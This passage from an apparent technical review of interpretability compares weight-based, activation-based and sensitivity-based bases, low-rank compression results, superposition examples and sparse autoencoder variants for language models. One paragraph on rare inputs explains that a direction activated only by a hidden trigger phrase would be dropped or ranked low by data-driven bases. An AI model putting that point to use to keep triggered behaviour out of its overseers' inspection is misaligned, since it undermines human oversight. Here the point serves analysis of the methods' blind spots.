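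For example, let "king" have the unembedding vector (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The read direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Adding (1, 0) to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it also makes "roi" more likely by the same factor. The write direction for gender is (1, −1). Adding it changes gender but not language.

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular, and they prove that it converts each read direction into the matching write direction. To estimate it, they assume that knowing the language of a random word from the vocabulary barely helps predict its gender. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes this inner product by whitening the unembedding vectors with their covariance Σ. The write direction is then Σ⁻¹ times the read direction. In the four-word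 example, this gives (1, −1), up to scale. If "reine" is removed, gender and language are not independent in the vocabulary, and the formula gives (2, −1), which changes language as well as gender.

Apart from its scale and the subtraction of the average unembedding vector, Σ equals W_UᵀW_U, the sensitivity matrix of the logits with respect to λ. The causal inner product therefore gives the step that raises a concept's score most for a given spread of changes across the vocabulary. Neither this step nor LIB's depends on the units, but the two generally differ because LIB's depends on the texts and this one depends on the vocabulary.

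In experiments on LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found evidence that their inner product reflects the structure of concepts. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions reported in this line of work appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Most pairs of directions in a whitened space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so perpendicular concept directions are weak evidence that the inner product is correct.

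### Overlap between weights and activations

The choice between these bases would matter less if trained weights had the same preferred directions as the activations. Suppose v is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue μ and of C with eigenvalue c. Then MCv = cμv, so PCA, the SVD and LIB all include v. They differ only in how they rank it, with PCA using c, the SVD using μ and LIB using cμ.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) measured this overlap in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. For each right singular vector of a weight matrix, they took its largest dot product with any eigenvector of the covariance of the matrix's inputs. They also compared the matrix's singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the singular values of a large random matrix. Singular values outside the range of that distribution suggest that training has changed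 the matrix in the corresponding directions.

The overlap was high mostly where the singular values fell outside the random range. In one of BERT's MLP input matrices, it exceeded 0.5 for both the largest and the smallest singular values, compared with about 0.12 for two unrelated sets of directions in 768 dimensions. The query, key and value matrices of Pythia and Llama also overlapped strongly with the activations at their largest singular values, while attention output matrices mostly stayed close to random and showed little overlap. A dot product of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the bases in these matrices are partly aligned but far from identical.

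In Pythia, the overlap was absent at the start of training. Directions with large singular values had begun to align after 1,000 updates, but in the MLP matrices, those with the smallest singular values aligned only late in training.

Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In Pythia's MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than removing some of the middle tenths. They suggest that training can lower a singular value because it helps to reduce one direction relative to the others. The ranking by cμ suggests another possible explanation, which is that a direction with a small singular value can still matter if the input varies a lot along it. For example, a direction with a singular value of 0.1 and a variance of 10,000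 contributes 100 to the output's variance, while one with a singular value of 1 and a variance of 1 contributes 1. Their overlap measure does not record whether the matching eigenvector has a large or small variance, so it cannot test this explanation.

Fine-tuning made BERT's small singular values more important. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning it on yes/no questions hardly affected its final accuracy, but removing the smallest tenth afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. The later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth, although a ranking by singular value alone would put its directions last.

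### Evidence from compression

Compression provides more evidence about which directions to keep. Low-rank methods replace a weight matrix W with a matrix Ŵ that reads fewer directions. As *LACE-SVD* (2026) explains, plain truncated SVD minimises the error in W itself. Activation-aware methods instead minimise the error in the layer's output, the average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖². SVD-LLM does this exactly. It takes the SVD of WC^½, where C is the average of xxᵀ without the mean subtracted, then drops the smallest terms and undoes the scaling. When activations have mean zero, it keeps the read directions that LIB would give if the next layer were the last. An earlier method, ASVD, rescales each coordinate by its typical size and ignores correlations between coordinates.

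In the small network, where the three neurons have a total variance of 10, keeping one term of the plain SVD leaves an average squared error of 2.5. Keeping one activation-aware term leaves 1.39. (The best prediction from x1 + x2 would leave 1.6, but truncating the plain SVD also fixes the output direction.)

*Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) states that plain truncation severely degrades large language models and compares several weighted alternatives on three such models. The methods used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for calibration and kept 90% of the parameters in the compressed layers. Each cell gives the perplexity, where lower is better, on WikiText-2 and then on C4, a collection of web pages.

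| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 5.3 / 8.1 | 6.1 / 9.5 | 9.7 / 15.5 |
| ASVD | 9.1 / 13.4 | 65.1 / 77.6 | 20.4 / 30.0 |
| SVD-LLM | 6.5 / 15.1 | 10.1 / 39.6 | 12.5 / 27.4 |
| IO-SVD | 6.1 / 12.8 | 8.4 / 23.2 | 11.0 / 23.7 |
| KL-SVD | 6.1 / 12.8 | 8.3 / 22.8 | 11.2 / 24.6 |
| Complete-SVD | 6.4 / 12.7 | 8.7 / 22.4 | 11.7 / 23.4 |

SVD-LLM did much better than ASVD on the calibration text, so correlations between activations matter. But on Mistral-7B, ASVD did better on C4, so part of what the full covariance captures is evidently specific to the calibration text. The gap between SVD-LLM's results on the calibration text and on C4 grows with stronger compression. With 70% of the parameters, its perplexity on Llama 3-8B was 34.6 on WikiText-2 and 376 on C4.

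The last three methods also weight errors by how strongly each direction of the layer's output affects the model's output. Like LIB, they therefore use both a covariance and a sensitivity matrix. Kalle and colleagues combine the two under the same independence approximation used in LIB's derivation. Adding the sensitivity matrix improved every result in the table relative to SVD-LLM. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports a perplexity of 19.47, against 34.17 for SVD-LLM, in a separate comparison at a 60% parameter rate with C4 as calibration text.

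KL-SVD and Complete-SVD differ only in how they weight changes in the logits. KL-SVD uses the probabilities that the model predicts on the calibration text, while Complete-SVD weights all logits equally and so relies less on that text. On WikiText-2, the source of the calibration text, Complete-SVD had 4–6% higher perplexity in five of six comparisons, but it had lower perplexity on C4 and on a third collection in all six.

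*FLRC* (2025) measured the effect of the calibration text on Llama-3.2-3B by swapping WikiText-2 and C4. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 7.81 on WikiText-2 and 11.33 on C4.

| Method and compression rate | Calibrated on WikiText-2 (WikiText-2 / C4) | Calibrated on C4 (WikiText-2 / C4) |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM, 10% | 14.72 / 48.03 | 38.01 / 29.63 |
| FLRC, 10% | 11.39 / 25.79 | 18.99 / 18.55 |
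| SVD-LLM, 20% | 26.95 / 120.92 | 117.74 / 53.78 |
| FLRC, 20% | 19.12 / 58.92 | 42.92 / 27.41 |

At the 20% rate, changing only the calibration text raised SVD-LLM's perplexity on WikiText-2 more than fourfold. *Swift-SVD* (2026) also found a marked loss after calibrating a model on C4 and testing it on WikiText-2 or on Alpaca, a set of instructions. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) traced the problem in LLaMA-7B to the choice of components, since calibrating on one dataset removed some that were essential for another.

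The covariance can also become outdated when the network changes. *AA-SVD* (2026) points out that many activation-aware methods measure each layer's inputs in the original model, although compressing earlier layers alters those inputs. An interpretability researcher who edits an early layer and keeps using the old LIB directions would face the same problem.

These experiments test sets of directions, not individual ones, so perplexity cannot show whether any single direction is meaningful.

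### Rare inputs and unused directions

Some dependence on data is appropriate, since a researcher explaining how a model handles legal texts should want directions that matter on those texts. The danger is using directions from one population of inputs to explain another, or pooling inputs so that a large group hides a small one.

Suppose 99% of the small network's inputs have variances of 4 and 1, and the remaining 1% have variances of 1 and 36. LIB's top read direction lies at 33 degrees for the pooled inputs and at 63 degrees for the rare ones alone. Keeping only the top pooled feature loses 14% of the next layer's variance on the common inputs but 58% on the rare ones. Keeping the top feature of a basis fitted to the rare inputs would lose 2% on those inputs. Keeping one term of the plain SVD loses 25% on both groups, which is worse than the pooled basis on common inputs but much better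 on rare ones.

One way to handle a basis's dependence on inputs is to compute separate bases for different kinds of text and measure the angles between them. Separate bases only help with inputs that the researcher thought to include. For compression, *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* replaces the fixed set of components with a router that selects a subset for each prompt.

A basis computed without data has the opposite weakness, since it can rank a direction first even if no input activates it, such as x1 + x2 when x2 always equals −x1. Trained language models may contain many such directions, since large parts of their singular value spectra still resemble those of random matrices.

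No finite sample can distinguish a direction that inputs never use from one they use very rarely. If only a hidden trigger phrase moves the activations along some direction, activations on ordinary text will have almost no variance along it, and LIB will drop the direction or rank it near the bottom. The weight SVD keeps the direction but doesn't distinguish it from those that training left close to their random starting point.

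## Superposition and the limit of one direction per dimension

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, any basis leaves some features without a direction, and better data or units cannot fix this. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed on language models for this reason. The basis directions may also not match any of the features, as can happen in a layer with two dimensions and three features.

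Let the features point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The activation is h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃, where the strengths a are never negative. The next layer has three neurons, and each reads along one feature's direction, so the rows of W are f₁, f₂ and f₃. Then

WᵀW = [[1.5, 0], [0, 1.5]].

A unit step in any direction produces a response of the same size, √1.5 or about 1.22, so any pair of perpendicular unit vectors is a valid set of singular vectors. Since the features are 120 degrees apart, such a pair can contain at most one of them. If it contains f₁, the other vector is (0, 1), and the coordinate along it is (√3/2)(a₂ − a₃). This coordinate is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, so its top and bottom examples would show two unrelated themes.

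The activations don't help to choose a basis either. If the three strengths are uncorrelated and have the same variance s, the covariance C is 1.5s times the identity matrix. PCA then can't single out any directions, and neither can LIB, because MC is also a multiple of the identity. Features that never occur together have negatively correlated strengths, but if all the pairs are equally correlated, C is still a multiple of the identity because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0. In a real sample, chance differences would determine the basis, which would be as unstable as any set of singular vectors with nearly equal singular values.

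A nonlinear network can still respond to each of the three features separately. If the neurons are ReLUs and only feature 1 is active, with strength a, they receive a, −a/2 and −a/2 and output a, 0 and 0. The Jacobian on this input has a single nonzero row, f₁, so its only singular vector with a nonzero singular value is the correct feature direction. The same holds for the other two features. But if each feature is active on a third of the inputs, averaging JᵀJ gives a sensitivity matrix M equal to 0.5 times the identity, which no longer identifies the individual feature directions.

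The rows of the mean Jacobian are f₁/3, f₂/3 and f₃/3, so they preserve the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, although the matrix's singular vectors are arbitrary. The J-lens also uses rows, one per vocabulary token, so it is not limited to one direction per dimension.

### When a basis is still useful

The example depends on the three features being equally strong. If feature 1 has a variance of 9 and the others have a variance of 1, C becomes diag(9.5, 1.5). The top direction of both PCA and LIB is exactly f₁, and feature 1 accounts for 95% of the variance along it, but features 2 and 3 still share the remaining direction. With variances of 9, 4 and 1, the top direction is 11 degrees away from f₁. A basis can therefore describe a few dominant features well while mixing the weaker ones.

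Training can lead a network to represent some features much better than others. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model that had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, with each feature 10% less important to the training loss than the one before. The model dropped the 10 least important features almost completely and represented the other 22 well. A basis for 8 dimensions has only 8 directions, so it could give separate directions to at most 8 of those 22 features.

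A basis can also work where only a few features occupy a subspace. Suppose feature 3 never occurs, and features 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and equally strong. PCA returns directions at −30 and 60 degrees, which are the difference and the sum of the two features. LIB can do better because its read directions don't have to be perpendicular. The vectors (1, 0.58) and (0, 1.15) read features 1 and 2 without interference. LIB returns exactly these read directions if one later neuron reads along the first vector and another reads along the second with twice the weight.

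The limit also applies to each matrix separately, not to the whole network. If three attention heads each read a different one of the three features, the top singular vector of each head's matrix is the correct direction for its feature, so together the heads supply all three directions. The toy model of Franco and colleagues, which stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, gave a similar result for the features that its head had to recognise.

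A mixture of related features can be informative. Suppose three features stand for Paris, Lyon and Marseille and point at −20, 0 and 20 degrees. If a neuron reads each one, the top singular vector lies at 0 degrees and accounts for 92% of the total squared response. That direction represents something like "French city", which may be as useful as the three separate names.

### What a larger dictionary gains and loses

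In the three-feature example, a sparse autoencoder could learn a dictionary of f₁, f₂ and f₃. An activation with one active feature would then need only one nonzero coefficient, whereas it often needs two in a two-direction basis.

However, the entries are no longer unique. Because the three directions add up to zero, (a, 0, 0) and (a + t, t, t) describe the same activation for any t. An SAE uses a rule such as a penalty on large entries to select among them, so its features depend partly on that rule.

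| | Complete basis | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most the number of dimensions | Set by the researcher |
| Coordinates of an activation | One set | Many sets, from which a sparsity rule selects |
| Reconstruction | Exact if all directions are kept | Approximate |
| Typical error under superposition | Mixes several features in one direction | Splits one feature into several, or varies between training runs |

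The splitting follows from the dictionary's size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A small SAE has one feature for base64 text, while a larger one has separate features for its digits, its letters and so on. The paper argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits such hierarchies.

Delisle and Tan found that some of the variation between runs arises because SAEs cover the dominant principal component with a different set of features each time. They reduced this variation in two ways, neither of which uses the later weights. When they removed the component from the SAE's input, two runs shared 73% to 99.5% of their 50 most important features. In another experiment, they kept the component but penalized the size of the entries, which raised the shared proportion from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost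 no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

Dictionaries don't always beat the original activations in practical tests. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, review benchmarks in which SAE features gave no consistent advantage for detecting concepts, locating causal variables or steering a model. In their view, the criticism about detecting concepts no longer applies to newer SAEs, including their own.

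### Training on the network's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the standard reconstruction error, which takes no account of later weights, with a measure of the change in the output. They insert the SAE's output ĥ into the frozen network in place of h and run the remaining layers. If y is the original set of next-token probabilities and ŷ is the new one, the loss is

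KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁,

where z is the list of dictionary entries. This is an end-to-end SAE. If a feature in the layer had no effect on the output, this loss would give no reason to spend a dictionary direction on it.

The inserted activations might produce the right output by a route that the original network does not use. To discourage this, a second version adds

(β/(L − l)) Σₖ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖²,

where the SAE is at layer l of L, and the sum covers the layers after it. This penalises differences in later activations but still not the reconstruction error at layer l itself.

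Braun and colleagues trained all three types on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, starting with 46,080 dictionary directions for 768 dimensions. The table compares SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts from its original 3.139.

| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

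With the same number of active features, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes reducing the compute by training on reconstruction alone and adding the KL term only for the last 5% of the tokens.

The basic end-to-end SAE reconstructed activations poorly, both in its own layer and in later ones. Averaged over most token positions in layer 6, its output was 31% as long as the original activation, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. Layer normalisation removes much of the effect of this shrinkage on the following blocks. The basic SAE's features also differed greatly between random seeds. Many dictionaries can therefore preserve the output about equally well, so preserving it is not enough to determine the directions. The version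 with the extra term, which also matches later activations, gave similar features across seeds, and its errors in later layers were close to the standard SAE's.

One group of features in layer 10 contains 593 from the standard SAE and only 2 from the end-to-end SAE with later layers. These features point away from the first principal component, along which the first token's activation is unusually large. The end-to-end SAE reproduced this component almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). Braun and colleagues describe the direction as having low functional importance, so here training with the end-to-end SAE's loss produced fewer features that the network hardly uses.

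### Preserving the output without stronger features

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested whether each direction in an end-to-end dictionary has a large effect on the output. They added a vector of fixed length along one SAE direction to the activations at layer 6 and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. They used features that were not active in the text and averaged the results over about 2 million tokens.

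Lee and Heimersheim compared SAEs with roughly 30 active features per token. Steps along the basic end-to-end features changed the output least. Standard features also had more effect than features from the end-to-end version with later layers when the steps were short, though the gap narrowed for longer steps. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the end-to-end directions are spread too evenly through activation space. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal sparsity may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same sparsity. Still, the result shows that a dictionary can preserve the output well as a whole even if a unit step along each of its directions has a modest effect.

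The choice of baseline matters for all tests of this kind. Every type of SAE feature had more effect than a random direction chosen uniformly. A harder baseline was the difference between two random vectors drawn with the covariance of real activations. Some SAEs' features had more effect than this baseline and others had less. For all three types of SAE, the features of sparser SAEs had larger effects. The harder baseline also largely explained an earlier finding that SAE reconstruction errors damage the output unusually badly for their size.

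### Selecting dictionary entries by gradient

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss but changed which dictionary entries an SAE may use. They started from a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Their gradient SAE ranks entry i by

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·∇ℒ|),

where dᵢ is the entry's dictionary direction and ∇ℒ is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. For example, suppose two entries have values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the loss changes by 0.00001 and 0.00004 per unit along their directions. With β = 100,000, the value Olmo and colleagues used, the scores are 2 and 4. If k is 1, the gradient SAE keeps the smaller entry.

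The argument for the change is that an error's size poorly predicts its effect. In GPT-2, disturbances of the same size differed in effect by up to a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. The gradient predicted these effects better than size did, especially for small disturbances in later layers.

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the TopK SAE and raised the model's loss slightly less. With k = 32, 34% of its dictionary was inactive in the test, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The biggest difference was in steering. For each feature, the researchers listed the words its direction promotes, as in the logit lens, then added the direction to activations from arbitrary texts. The gradient SAE's directions raised the probability of their words more than five times as much on average, and raised other words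 less. This was mostly because fewer of its features had no effect, not because some were unusually powerful.

This test favours features that promote words directly, since a feature that acts through later layers may have an uninformative word list. The selection rule also complicates interpretation because the loss depends on which token actually comes next. The same activation can therefore receive different features depending on a word the model has not yet received as input.

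### Sparse connections between dictionaries

The paired SAEs in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* use derivatives to favour features with few connections, not directions with a large effect. Farnik and colleagues trained two TopK SAEs, on an MLP's input x and output y, with the combined loss

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

Here x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions, and Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. With two dictionaries of 32,000 features, J has about a billion entries per token. But each SAE keeps only k features, so at k = 32 at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. This sparsity made it possible to train a pair of SAEs in about 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE.

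Raising λ made the Jacobian sparser but eventually harmed reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. For Pythia-410M, the researchers chose λ = 0.5, at which the model's loss was only slightly higher than with standard SAEs. A penalty on the size of derivatives could shrink them all without making them sparser, so the researchers checked their distribution. The largest derivatives stayed about the same size while the total fell, which indicates real sparsity.

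The derivatives also closely predicted the effect of a larger step, lowering an input feature by 1 from a median value of 2.5, on the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs. In a sample of 10,000 connections in a smaller model, 88% were straight lines over the range of values tested. Another 10% were zero up to a threshold, where they jumped and then rose in a straight line. The objection that a derivative describes only tiny steps is therefore weak for these MLPs, though the tests changed only one feature at a time within a single MLP.

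### Projecting onto high-gain directions

*Shaped SAEs* combines the J-lens with dictionary learning. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues take the SVD of the mean Jacobian from a middle layer to the final layer, J = UΣVᵀ. They call the directions with the r largest singular values "live" and the rest "quiet". Before training an SAE, they project each activation onto the live directions:

h_live = V_live V_liveᵀ h

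The experiments mainly used Gemma-2-2B, keeping 1,536 of its 2,304 dimensions at layers 12 and 20. The dictionary still has 16,000 or 32,000 directions, so it isn't limited to one per dimension. But projecting onto fewer dimensions can merge features before the dictionary is trained. In the three-feature example, projecting onto the x axis sends features 2 and 3 to the same point, and no dictionary can separate them afterwards.

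They first tested the projection without an SAE, using simple classifiers to detect properties such as a text's topic or sentiment from between 1 and 32 coordinates. On a benchmark of 36 tasks, the projected activations gave higher accuracy than the originals at both layers and for all four values of r. On a broader set of 113 tasks, accuracy was about equal at layer 12 and slightly higher at layer 20. The projection seems to make some concepts easier to find in a few coordinates. However, they did not compare it with a projection onto random directions or principal components, so the benefit may not come from downstream sensitivity.

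Most of this benefit disappeared once they trained SAEs. They used a new SAE design, which applies a learned linear transformation and then uses each dictionary direction for both reading and writing. It beat existing SAEs on the 36 tasks with or without the projection. The projected version was consistently better than the unprojected one in only one of the four main settings, layer 12 with 80 active features, and was similar in the other three. On the 113 tasks, the new SAEs were only marginally better than existing ones.

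The projection also made the output worse. The next table gives the percentage of the model's performance that remained, where 0% is the performance with the activation set to zero and 100% is the performance with it unchanged.

| Layer, active features | SAE on original activations | SAE on projected activations | Projection without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 40 | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| 12, 80 | 99% | 94% | 95% |
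| 20, 40 | 97% | 89% | 92% |
| 20, 80 | 98% | 90% | 92% |

The unprojected SAEs explained 86–92% of the variance in the original activations. The projected SAEs explained 79–86% of the variance in the projected ones, which is a different target.

Dropping the quiet third of the dimensions causes most of the loss in performance. When the researchers added the exact quiet component back to the SAE's reconstruction, performance returned to 99% in every setting. "Quiet" means low average gain, because the Jacobian averages effects on the final layer. The researchers say quiet directions may still carry meaning and may matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers, but they leave open what these directions represent.

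### Whether the features become easier to name

Braun and colleagues had one language model explain each feature from five of its top examples, and another use the explanation to predict the feature's values on other high-value examples. They scored about 200 features per SAE and compared the standard type with the end-to-end type that includes later layers. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the average scores differed by −0.01, −0.01 and 0.03 at layers 2, 6 and 10, none of them statistically significant differences. Among SAEs with similar effects on the model's loss, the end-to-end features scored higher by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02, and the first two differences were significant.

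The end-to-end SAEs in the latter comparison had about half as many active features per token as the standard ones. Since the advantage vanished when sparsity was similar, it probably came from greater sparsity rather than directly from training on the output. The better loss still helps indirectly by letting a researcher use a sparser SAE without harming the model's predictions more.

The other methods show no clearer sign of an advantage. Olmo and colleagues asked three people to judge whether each of 384 features had a single meaning, without telling them which SAE it came from. The raters scored gradient and TopK features about equally, and end-to-end features slightly lower. That end-to-end SAE lacked the term for later layers, which may explain why the result differs from Braun and colleagues'. Jacobian SAEs had almost the same automated scores as standard ones. Delafrooz Noroozi and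 colleagues also scored their features automatically, but did not report average scores comparing projected with unprojected activations.

Automated scores may also miss real differences. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a feature responds to new texts similar to its top examples, not how much it affects later computation. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of such texts. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which standard SAEs scored about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones, so a high score does not show that a feature is part of the computation the network has learned. The sparsity of the Jacobian, however, differed between trained and random networks.

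Training on the output may help more by reducing the number of features a person has to examine. In layer 6, the standard SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "posted by", while the end-to-end SAE with later layers had broader features for "by" and "from". Both kinds are easy to name, but the end-to-end SAE used 15,000 features in total, compared with 26,000 for the standard SAE. It also preserved the model's predictions slightly better.
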